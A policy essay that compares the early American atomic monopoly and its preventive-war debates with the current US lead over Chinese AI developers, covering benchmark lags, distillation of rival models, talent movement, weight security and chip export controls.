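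The United States had very few nuclear bombs until 1948. The official figures in the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* show this, as do the higher figures in Scott Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*.

| Year | Department of Energy | Gartner |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
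| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |
| 1950 | 299 | 369 |

In April 1947 none of the bombs was ready for use, because the military stored them as parts. Few Americans knew any of this. In a 1949 speech, Senator Brien McMahon, who had written the country's main law on atomic energy, asked whether the United States had five bombs, fifty or five hundred (Federation of American Scientists, *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy*, 2010). Stalin was better informed because Fuchs had helped Moscow work out that the United States had only a handful of bombs, according to Carnegie Quarterly.

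In October 1949 the chemist Harold Urey complained that guarding "the Secret" had also made America's own programme inefficient, according to *Soviet May Catch U.S. In Bomb Race In Two Years*.

American officials hoped the bomb would make Soviet negotiators more flexible, but the Soviets were stubborn at the first postwar meeting of foreign ministers, in London in September 1945. Holloway explains that Stalin expected pressure and thought giving way would invite more, so he ordered a policy of "tenacity and steadfastness". By the end of 1948, communists loyal to Moscow governed most of eastern Europe. Stalin did not expect war soon and told a journalist that atomic bombs could only frighten people with weak nerves.

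The clearest attempt to use the bomb for political ends came during the Berlin blockade. In June 1948 the Soviet Union cut the roads and railways into the western half of the city. The following month Truman sent B-29s to Europe, the same type of bomber that had attacked Hiroshima, although these planes could not carry atomic bombs. American and British aircraft supplied the city for almost a year, until Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949. The monopoly did not stop him from starting the blockade, though fear of war may have helped keep his forces from shooting down the transport planes.

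These cases are a weak test of nuclear threats because the United States hardly made any. Truman never explicitly threatened the Soviet Union with the bomb, and his officials had no clear plan for using it to win concessions. The bomb was more useful for reassurance. Holloway argues that it offset the large Soviet army in Europe and gave Americans the confidence to promise to defend western Europe in the North Atlantic Treaty of April 1949. He thinks it made Stalin both more cautious about war and less willing to compromise.

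Later research supports this view but does not settle it. In *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy*, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann examined about 200 threats between 1918 and 2001 in which one state demanded that another give something up or change its behaviour. Nuclear-armed states succeeded about a fifth of the time, and other states nearly a third. Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that nuclear weapons are poor tools for seizing territory, and that using them would damage the attacker so much that opponents do not believe the threat in an ordinary dispute. Nuclear threats are more believable when the owner's survival is at stake.

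Matthew Kroenig disagrees. He studied 20 crises between nuclear-armed states and found that the side with the larger arsenal was more likely to get what it wanted. Both sides had bombs in all of his cases, so they are more relevant to the years after 1949 than to the American monopoly. A better objection to Sechser and Fuhrmann is that a frightened state may concede before anyone threatens it, or avoid provoking the stronger state at all, and their count of threats would miss these successes. But Stalin refused to give way in eastern Europe even though he could see that he lacked the bomb, so this objection does not show that the monopoly was a way to win concessions from him.

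Alex Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, extends the point to AI. He notes that nuclear powers have often struggled against opponents with no nuclear weapons. He doubts that a country could use a nuclear monopoly to win everyday international disputes, even if AI somehow gave it a reliable one.

### The case for striking before the lead ended

Some Americans concluded that if the monopoly was going to end soon, the United States should use it before then. The historian Marc Trachtenberg describes their reasoning in "A 'Wasting Asset'", an article on American strategy between 1949 and 1954. A wasting asset loses value with time, as a lease does. He shows that interest in preventive war was much more widespread, in the Air Force and elsewhere, than historians had generally assumed. Gian Gentile, who studied the period's military planning, also found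 the idea widespread after 1945, but says its supporters were often cryptic about it because Americans disliked the thought of striking first.

In January 1946 Groves wrote that if the United States were "ruthlessly realistic", it would allow no country outside its firm alliances to make atomic weapons, and would destroy the plants of any that tried. In 1948 Winston Churchill, then leader of the opposition in Britain, privately urged the Americans to tell the Soviet Union to leave Berlin and eastern Germany or see its cities razed. He thought the West would never have a better time to make this threat.

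Calls for preventive war continued after the Soviet test. At the end of 1949 the Soviet Union had made only enough plutonium for three bombs, including the one it had tested, so the United States had lost its monopoly but still had a huge lead. In August 1950 the secretary of the navy, Francis Matthews, said publicly that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace, and the State Department disowned his speech. Days later the Air Force suspended the head of its Air War College, General Orvil Anderson, after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet bomb sites in a week.

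The earlier formula helps to explain the hurry. The sooner a leader expects its monopoly to end, the less the monopoly is worth to it and the more it might hope to gain by making it permanent by force. Suppose a monopoly is worth 40 a year to its owner, who discounts the future at 5 percent. Its present value is 145 if it lasts four years, 506 if it lasts 20, as Groves expected, and 800 if it is permanent. An owner who expects four years would therefore expect a war that made the monopoly permanent to add 655, while one who expects 20 years would expect it to add only 294.

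The sum leaves out the costs of the war and the danger of living with a hostile nuclear power. That danger worried the advocates more than any lost gains did. The sum also assumes that the war succeeds permanently, and a strike that only delays the rival is worth far less.

If this is right, the long forecasts may have helped keep the peace. On 1 August 1949 a New York Times correspondent wrote that the Soviet Union could not produce bombs before 1952, according to *Russia Cannot Make Atomic Bombs Until 1952, Is Claim*. He welcomed the "few precious years" this left to find a way to live together. Someone who knew the first Soviet test was four weeks away might have drawn a more dangerous conclusion.

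A leader can also hurry without attacking. After the Soviet test, Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb and asked for a review of national strategy. The resulting document, NSC 68, warned that the Soviet Union could launch a surprise nuclear attack within four or five years, and called for rapid rearmament. Paul Nitze, who led the drafting, thought the prospect of war "considerably greater" than the previous autumn, according to *NSC-68*, a chapter in a biography of him. The rearmament looked unrealistic in April 1950, but the Korean War began in June, and American defence spending tripled between 1950 and 1953.

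### Why the United States did not attack

For several years the United States did not have the means to win a preventive war, and starting one would have led to the Soviet occupation of western Europe. In May 1949 a committee of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officers, reported that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. In the war plan that followed from this finding, as Holloway describes it, Soviet armies would overrun western Europe despite the bombing. The Allies would try to hold Britain and North Africa, and would then have to fight their way back onto the Continent much as they had in 1944.

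The American arsenal became decisive only after the monopoly had ended. Holloway told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History about a later study by Russia's weapons laboratory, which found that even the roughly 1,000 fission bombs the United States had in 1953 could not have won a war. By 1957, with hydrogen bombs, the United States could have turned the Soviet Union into a radioactive desert.

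Moral and political objections also mattered. Truman defended his decision to bomb Japan but did not want to use the weapon again. The public was tired of war, and the army had sent most of its soldiers home. NSC 68 rejected a surprise attack, partly because many Americans would find it repugnant and doubt that such a war was just. CIA analysts, who had misjudged the Soviet bomb, helped calm the government by correctly judging that Stalin was unlikely to attack the West.

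American planners also doubted that they could control a defeated Soviet Union. In August 1948, State Department planners under the diplomat George Kennan concluded that occupying the entire country would be neither profitable nor practical, given its size, its population and the differences in language and custom. They expected to negotiate with some Russian authority even after a victory. This considerably weakens the argument for striking first, because an attack would only have delayed the Soviet bomb unless the victor could inspect and police the country for decades.

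It is hard to tell which objection was decisive, because they all applied at the same time. Lack of means probably mattered most to military planners before 1950. But most people who opposed preventive war did not know how few bombs there were, so they must have had other reasons. The idea of preventive war returned as the arsenal grew. In 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that they might have to consider whether their duty to future generations required starting a war at the most favourable moment. He did not start one, so a shortage of bombs cannot fully explain the restraint.

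### How AI differs from the bomb

Atomic bombs earn no income, so the American monopoly could benefit the United States only through security and influence over other governments. Stalin could therefore take away much of its value by refusing to be intimidated. A company or country that leads in AI can sell its systems and use them to produce more at home, even if its rivals don't give way to it. This makes a lead in AI more valuable, but it may also make the leader less eager for war, since it would have profitable trade to lose.

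Bombs also do not help people design better bombs. A hydrogen bomb needs a fission bomb to set it off, but people still had to invent the design. The Soviet Union tested a full hydrogen bomb three years after the United States, compared with four years for the first fission bomb, and Holloway believes its physicists worked out the design themselves. Robert Norris (2013) argues in *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* that the Soviet Union eventually matched each of the later American advances he reviews, such as smaller warheads and more accurate missiles. If AI systems do more and more of the research on their successors, an AI leader could instead keep pulling ahead, and the nuclear record would be a poor guide.

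Today's main rivals in AI already have nuclear weapons, which the Soviet Union did not have in 1945. An American attack on the Soviet Union then risked the loss of western Europe to Soviet armies, but not nuclear retaliation against American cities. A preventive war between the United States and China would risk that retaliation.

A stolen AI model is also much more useful than a stolen bomb design. After Fuchs sent his sketch, the Soviet Union still needed four years and hundreds of thousands of workers to build a bomb from it. A thief who copied a model's trained parameters could run the model as soon as he had enough computer chips.

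## How Chinese developers kept close to American AI models, 2023–2026

Since early 2025, most independent tests have put the best Chinese AI models between three and ten months behind the best American ones. American companies keep the trained parameters of their strongest models secret, as the US government did with the design of its atomic bomb. But unlike the government, which never had to sell the bomb, the companies have to sell access to their models to earn anything from them. Every customer sees the model's answers, and a competitor can use those answers to train another model.

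The gap was wider in 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4 that March. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, took more than a year to match it. The first to do so came from Meta, another American company. Chinese developers drew close at the start of 2025.

### Measuring the lag

To measure a lag, testers take a new Chinese model, find the earliest American model that did about as well on the same tests, and count the months between the two releases. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into one index, which it used in October 2025 and again in May 2026 to compare open-weight models with the best models of any kind. Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so the results are a rough guide to China's position, though they leave out Chinese models whose parameters are private.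 Epoch AI also has an index for hacking alone, and its *Open-weight models* gives a result from that index for October 2026.

Two government bodies run tests of their own. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models' hacking skills for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. It gave each model 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and simulated attacks on computer networks, one of which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests mathematics, science and software engineering as well as hacking. In spring 2026 it assessed V4 Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It later tested a model from Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu, for *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

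| Tester | Models | Subject | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Open-weight models of January–September 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 months |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models to October 2025 | General | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models of January–May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | General | About 8 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
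| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | General | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, tested by October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

The figures show no clear trend, since AISI's fell while Epoch AI's general figure rose by a month. The choice of test seems to matter as much as the date. AISI got four months from the short tasks and seven from the simulated attacks. It considers the attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

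Epoch AI's average of four months is less precise than it looks. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on the index. Its score falls between those of OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released that November, which suggests a lag of five to eight months for this model. But the margin of error on its score runs from 148 to 159, which includes the 158 scored by GPT-5.5, released by OpenAI three days later.

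### What the tests can miss

Developers can choose to publish tests on which their models do well. V4 Pro looked about two months behind the leading American models on the tests DeepSeek published, but CAISI measured a gap of eight months. CAISI had fixed its list of tests in advance and included some that nobody outside could have trained on. V4 Pro scored 97 percent on a public set of competition mathematics problems, and GPT-5.5 scored 100. On a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Old public tests are often too easy to show differences between the best models, and their questions may be in the training data.

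Popularity is also a poor guide to the gap between American and Chinese models. On the Arena website, people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer, and the site turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* uses these ratings to conclude that the gap "has effectively closed". The best Chinese model was 5 points behind the best American one in February 2025 and 39 points behind in March 2026. The report also gives the 39-point gap as 2.7 percent, but that percentage means very little because the scale has no natural zero. A lead of 39 points means winning about 56 percent of the votes, leaving ties aside.

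Voters may also fail to notice the differences that matter most. In July 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 came first in an Arena ranking for building the visible parts of websites, ahead of the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI. But according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*, it solved only about 39 percent of a set of research-level mathematics problems on which some American models scored close to 90 percent.

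All these measures count from the date of public release. A company can use a model internally for months before selling it, so the leader's advantage may be larger than outside testers can see.

### Published methods and released weights

The clearest case of diffusion through published methods began in September 2024, when OpenAI released a preview of its o1 model. Most earlier models answered straight away, but o1 first worked through a long chain of reasoning, which made it much better at mathematics and programming. OpenAI said it had trained o1 with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and the training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. It withheld the details and hid the full reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

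DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. According to Stanford HAI, DeepSeek trained R1 by having it write a group of answers to each question and scoring them with fixed rules, such as checking whether the final number was right. Training favoured the answers that scored better than the rest of their group. This made training simpler because DeepSeek did not need a second model to judge the answers or people to label examples of good reasoning.

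DeepSeek learned from OpenAI's o1 that a reasoning model would work, much as Soviet physicists had learned from Hiroshima that an atomic bomb would. AI developers can act on such knowledge much faster than the Soviet Union could because they don't have to mine uranium or build reactors.

DeepSeek then published its method and R1's parameters, so anyone could build on them, including other Chinese developers and the American companies it was chasing. A company cannot take back parameters once people have downloaded them.

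American companies have released parameters too, but by 2025 these were of little use to the best Chinese developers. In July 2025 the Chinese internet company Alibaba released an open-weight model that scored 146 on Epoch AI's index. The open-weight model OpenAI released in August scored 141. OpenAI kept its lead by giving away a model well short of GPT-5, which it launched two days later and which scored 150.

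### Training on a rival's answers

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The developer gives the teacher a set of questions or tasks, keeps the useful answers, and trains the student to produce similar ones. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run.

DeepSeek's paper on R1 shows why training on a stronger model's answers is attractive. DeepSeek tried two ways of improving the reasoning of a mid-sized Alibaba model. Reinforcement learning, which left the model to discover good reasoning by trial and error, raised its score on a mathematics competition to 47 percent. Training on answers written by R1 raised it to 73 percent, because the model could learn from reasoning that R1 had already found.

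Distillation also saves computing power, which is scarce in China. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that a developer can pay for one expensive answer and then use it many times. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* carries his account and Reuters' November 2026 review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents. Reuters found that distillation of American models had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use, and that some firms had written software to automate it.

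For a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them, and assembled 10,750 examples to further train an Alibaba model. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using two OpenAI models to produce training material in languages other than Chinese. A February 2026 paper, written with the food-delivery company Meituan, described using OpenAI's GPT-4o to teach a smaller model how to divide programming work among AI agents.

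These papers are good evidence that the practice is common, because the people doing it wrote them. They are weaker evidence of how China's best models got so close to America's. GPT-4o was almost two years old when the Meituan paper appeared, and a model can't reach the frontier by copying one that fell behind it long ago.

The more serious allegations come from the American companies. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic alleged that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. It said the developers mainly targeted Claude's reasoning, programming and ability to use other software. Anthropic also said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign,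 MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If so, a rival started learning from the new model almost as soon as Anthropic released it.

Anthropic says it is highly confident about who was responsible, and that other companies saw the same activity in some cases. Outsiders cannot check these claims, and Anthropic has an interest in the matter because it supports controls on selling advanced chips to China and presented the campaigns as a further reason for them. The number of exchanges is weak evidence of how much any model improved. DeepSeek accounts for less than 1 percent of the alleged total, but the 150,000 exchanges attributed to it are 30 times the number of o1 answers that the Shanghai researchers used.

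Chinese officials and companies have mostly defended distillation or denied relying on it. When American officials raised the subject at meetings in Chengdu in July 2026, their Chinese counterparts called it a standard way to develop AI. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments, an American official told Reuters. In August *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theoretical magazine, defended distillation as a way to keep AI open to the whole world, according to the newsletter AI Under Heaven. Moonshot said Kimi K3 had improved because of changes to its architecture, not because of distillation, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

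Distillation is not illegal in itself. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of service, so a developer who distils their models to build a competitor may be breaking a contract. A developer who opens accounts under false identities may be committing fraud. It is much less clear whether a model's answers are its maker's intellectual property.

### How much does distillation explain?

An American official told Reuters that US officials believe industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

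The record of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, supports the second view. ByteDance has had a policy against distilling other companies' closed models since 2023, according to AI Under Heaven. Yet it had the highest-rated Chinese model on the Arena in March 2026. The Arena is an imperfect test, and nobody outside ByteDance knows how well its staff followed the policy. But if they mostly did, a Chinese company could get at least as close to American models as its rivals without this kind of copying.

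The blog post *On Kimi K3* similarly argues that distillation from Claude clearly explains some, but nowhere near all, of the improvement in Moonshot's Kimi K3. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open-weight model, and its size explains much of that improvement. A preliminary, unofficial estimate of its score on Epoch AI's index also fell exactly on the trend set by earlier Chinese models.

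A better test would be to stop the distillation and see whether the lag grows. The American companies began something like this in the autumn of 2026, but the United States tightened its chip controls soon afterwards, so the effects of the two measures will be hard to tell apart.

### Can a copier overtake?

Distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full range of abilities, because the student model learns only from the answers its developer collects. It may match its teacher on those tasks and remain much weaker on others. This may partly explain Kimi K3's uneven results. In a joint test by AISI and CAISI, it did far worse than the leading American models at turning software flaws into working attacks, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason. American companies train their public models to refuse many such requests,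 which would leave a distiller with few good examples to learn from. Even with distillation, developers still need a great deal of computing power to build a capable student.

Some Chinese developers think copying will keep them in second place. AI Under Heaven relays a report by the Chinese outlet LatePost that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told his AI staff not to distil any outside models. He reasoned that distillation would let ByteDance keep closing the gap with Claude but would hardly ever let it pull ahead. The Information, an American outlet, reported that the motive was to avoid trouble with the White House, though both accounts may be true. The Shanghai researchers who distilled o1 had also cautioned that relying too much on the technique could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for others to make the next breakthrough. DeepSeek likewise concluded in its R1 paper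 that going beyond current limits might still require stronger underlying models and more reinforcement learning.

The Soviet Union had mixed results from copying American technology. AI Under Heaven cites the historian Chris Miller, who argues that Soviet engineers ensured they would always be behind in computer chips by copying American ones exactly. But the Soviet Union also copied the first American atomic bomb, and its physicists then seem to have worked out the hydrogen bomb for themselves. One difference is that American chips improved so quickly that each copy was out of date by the time Soviet factories could make it, while a copied atomic bomb could still destroy a city years later.

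AI looks more like chips in this respect, since a model that led the field a year ago now attracts little interest. But DeepSeek's work on reasoning and efficiency suggests that its researchers can do more than copy. A developer may also copy for a while to save money, then spend the savings on original research.

### Departing staff and thieves

Skilled people carried much of Britain's textile technology abroad, although Parliament passed laws to stop them. The United States does not ban AI researchers from taking jobs in China, and California, where most leading American developers are based, does not enforce contracts that stop staff from joining a competitor. In 2025 Wu Yonghui left Google to lead AI research at ByteDance, and Yao Shunyu left OpenAI for the Chinese company Tencent. Researchers like them know which experiments worked and which failed, and companies rarely publish the failures.

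Returning staff were only part of the reason Chinese developers kept close. In a 2025 study for the Hoover Institution, an American think tank, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston found that more than half of DeepSeek's researchers had never left China to study or work. China trains large numbers of AI researchers at home, whereas Samuel Slater was one of very few people in America who could build a working cotton mill in 1790. A ban on emigration from the United States would not have stopped DeepSeek from releasing R1.

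In the best-known theft case, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied confidential files about the chips, networks and software in the company's AI data centres while secretly working with Chinese technology firms. A jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. He did not take a model. His files could have helped a company build the computers to train one, but that would still have taken a lot of money and time.

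Stealing a model's parameters would be much more useful. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND study, Sella Nevo and colleagues identified 38 ways an attacker could steal them from a developer. They also defined five security levels, the highest of which should withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. They thought developers would need to invest far more to reach that level, and would probably need help from government security agencies.

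Stealing a model's weights could cut a follower's lag on that model from months to days, if the follower had enough chips to run it. The stolen weights would not show the follower how to build the next model. Distillation and hiring staff provide less at a time, but a follower can keep benefiting from them as the leader's models improve.

### Attempts to stop distillation

The leading American companies want to keep selling access to their models, so they have tried to make the models' answers harder to collect and less useful to a competitor. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and in February 2026 it said it was sharing technical signs of distillation with other AI developers, cloud companies and the authorities. Sharing helps because a developer blocked by one company can otherwise turn to another company's model.

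The US government has mostly responded to distillation with warnings. The White House issued a memorandum about it in April 2026. In July the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wrote that sanctions "will be on the table" for covert, industrial-scale distillation that amounted to theft. He also threatened to use the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American firms may not supply without a licence. By mid-October the government had not put any Chinese developer on the list over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026). Anthropic has asked Congress to make industrial-scale distillation illegal.

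The threats seem to have worried Chinese developers somewhat. Some have asked the industry ministry in Beijing how to distinguish ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection of its answers, according to a person who spoke to Reuters.

The companies' own defences may have had more effect. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had disrupted further campaigns by several Chinese developers, including Z.ai and Moonshot, and OpenAI said it had stopped an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning. In October Anthropic added safeguards to protect Claude's reasoning. By late November, unnamed sources were describing the crackdown as a threat to Chinese model development (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026).

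Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told VOA he expected these defences to have a fairly quick but limited effect. Developers use other models' answers mostly in the later stages of training, when they refine what a model can already do. The defences should therefore slow the smaller updates that Chinese companies release between their main models. He thought limits on computing power would do more to delay the main models.

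The cost of these defences belongs under c in the formula for the prize. Stricter checks turn away or annoy some honest customers, and hiding a model's reasoning makes it harder for users to find its mistakes. A company could protect itself completely by keeping its best model for its own use, but it would give up the revenue from selling it. It would give up less if the model were mainly useful for AI research. British machine makers had a similar problem, since foreigners could learn to make a machine from one sold abroad.

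### What a four-month lag is worth

A lag in months does not tell us how far ahead the leader is, because that also depends on how fast models are improving. Suppose capability has some measure that can double, such as the length of the tasks a model can complete. If it doubles every T months and the follower is L months behind, then the leader is ahead by a factor of

**2^(L/T)**

If AI capability doubles every four months, the leader is twice as capable as a follower four months behind. If capability doubled every month instead, the same lag would make the leader sixteen times as capable, and the follower would have to cut its lag to one month to stay at half the leader's level.

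The leader's advantage can therefore grow while the lag shrinks. AISI's estimate of the lag in hacking fell from 6–10 months to 4–7, with midpoints of 8 and 5.5 months. If capability had doubled every eight months in the first period and every four in the second, the leader's advantage at those midpoints would have risen from a factor of 2 to about 2.6. *On Kimi K3* makes the same point about Moonshot. It puts the company four to six months behind, which is less than before, but says that each month now contains more progress.

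The joint test of Kimi K3 shows that a lag of a few months can mean a large difference in capability. AISI had seen two American models make an unusually large jump in hacking ability in April 2026, about three months before Kimi K3 came out in July. Given 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's engine, the leading American models built attacks that took full control in 20 cases, while Kimi K3 did so in none. If Chinese models made the same jump by the end of 2026, the lag would still be well under a year.

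A large capability gap matters less when the follower's model is good enough for the job. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. A customer who needs only those tasks done may not pay much extra for a model that can also do harder ones.

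The value of dominance depends heavily on whether the leader has to rely on one model or can keep replacing it. At the earlier discount rate of 5 percent, capturing 100 a year is worth about 33 if it lasts only four months. If the leader always releases a better model before the follower catches up, it can keep capturing 100 a year, which is worth 2,000. But it has to pay for each new model, and these costs could take up much of the gain.

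The company could renew its lead like this for decades and still leave a government very little time to exploit any particular advance. The American nuclear monopoly lasted about four years, twelve times as long as a four-month lag, and for most of it the United States was still trying to build enough bombs to matter militarily.

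## Export controls on advanced chips

A Chinese developer can learn from an American model's answers, but it still needs tens of thousands of advanced chips to train a frontier model. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted which advanced chips companies may sell to China. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. American companies would probably have bought most of this computing power even without the controls, because they spend far more on AI. Even so, the controls are the best current evidence that a leader can keep an important input to AI from its main rival.

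### Why chips are hard to copy

Nvidia, an American company, dominates the market for AI chips. It designs the chips but has no factories, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes them on discs of silicon. TSMC projects a pattern of light onto each disc, etches the pattern into the surface, and repeats this for dozens of layers to build billions of tiny switches called transistors.

The finest chip patterns require extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells machines that print with it. ASML restricts exports of its high-end machines to China, according to BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies. ASML and its partners spent about two decades developing the extreme ultraviolet machine before factories used it for mass production. Its laser vaporises droplets of molten tin tens of thousands of times a second to produce the light, and mirrors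 steer the light through a vacuum because air and glass would absorb it.

Because of export controls, SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, prints chips with older machines. It can make fine patterns by printing a layer in several passes, but the extra passes slow production and create more chances for error. Epoch AI puts SMIC's best process at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, about half the density of the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its newest chips.

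The logic die, the piece of silicon that does the calculating, also needs a constant supply of data, which it gets from stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM comes mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. In a step called packaging, TSMC mounts the die and the memory side by side on a base with thousands of fine connections. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* tracks TSMC's advanced silicon, its packaging and HBM as the critical supplies for AI chips. Japanese companies provide many of the chemicals and other machines used to make chips.

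Making advanced chips takes experienced engineers as well as equipment. Engineers have to adjust hundreds of steps until most of the chips on a wafer work, and they never write down much of what they learn. Even TSMC, which already had this experience, began building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and did not start mass production there until late 2024.

A stolen chip is also worth less than a stolen model, because it provides only one chip's computing power and someone has to carry it across a border.

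### The rules and the ways round them

The first rules, in October 2022, restricted chips according to how fast they calculated and how fast they exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia then designed two chips for China, the A800 and H800, that calculated about as fast as its best products but exchanged data more slowly. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese customers bought nearly 240,000 of them in a year. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) ended those sales.

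Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had only about 15 percent of the computing power of its contemporary, the H200, but its very fast memory access made it good at running already-trained models. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s before the United States stopped the sales in April 2025. The United States allowed sales again three months later, but China then restricted H20 imports (Becher 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*).

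In December 2024 the United States also restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and the tools for making it. The following month the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended licensing to most of the world. The Trump administration shelved it in May 2025, and Chinese companies could keep renting Nvidia chips in other countries.

On 8 December 2025, President Donald Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to China, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire calls the H200 the most powerful AI chip the United States had ever approved for export there. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials would judge each license application on its merits instead of presuming they should refuse it. Conditions published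 in the Federal Register limited shipments of each product to half the number sold in the United States.

By May 2026, Nvidia and its American competitor AMD had asked to sell 3.4 million H200s and comparable chips, and officials had approved about 880,000 of them, according to the Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). An H200 is about as fast as the H100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2022. The approvals therefore covered about as much computing power as Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will produce in all of 2026, by Epoch AI's estimate. But Nvidia shipped only a limited number of chips and had stopped by November.

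The government then tightened the rules on chips outside China. Guidance in May 2026 confirmed that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries needed licences to receive advanced chips, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). On 16 November the Commerce Department announced a rule restricting remote access to chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) explains that a data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence to give Chinese-owned companies access to more computing power than about 750 H100s. Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless an American company will use them and meets reporting requirements. Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt.

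Data centres that already serve Chinese customers have until February 2027 to get a licence or drop those customers, so the rule's full effect is still unknown. In an early sign, the Malaysian arm of Damac, which supplies data centres to Alibaba, cancelled a $49 million land purchase the day after the rule took effect, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*. Officials expect to decide applications case by case, but the exemption will be hard to police because companies such as ByteDance develop advanced models and run ordinary commercial services from the same region.

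China's foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and promised "necessary measures", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). That week, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said no further restrictions on older Nvidia chips were necessary.

### How much computing power China has

ChinaTalk counted the chips available to Chinese developers, grouped by how the developers obtained them. It measured each chip's theoretical computing power in H100 equivalents.

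| Source | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese chip makers | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Remote access to chips abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The total is about 14 percent of the world's AI computing power, higher than Epoch AI's 10 percent largely because it includes rented chips outside China. A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on what Chinese developers would need to train and run their models, also came to about 2.8 million. The remote access figure is the least certain, because cloud companies do not publish who uses their chips. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, puts remote access at about 24 percent of China's computing power in 2026 and smuggling at 22 percent, according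 to Mint.

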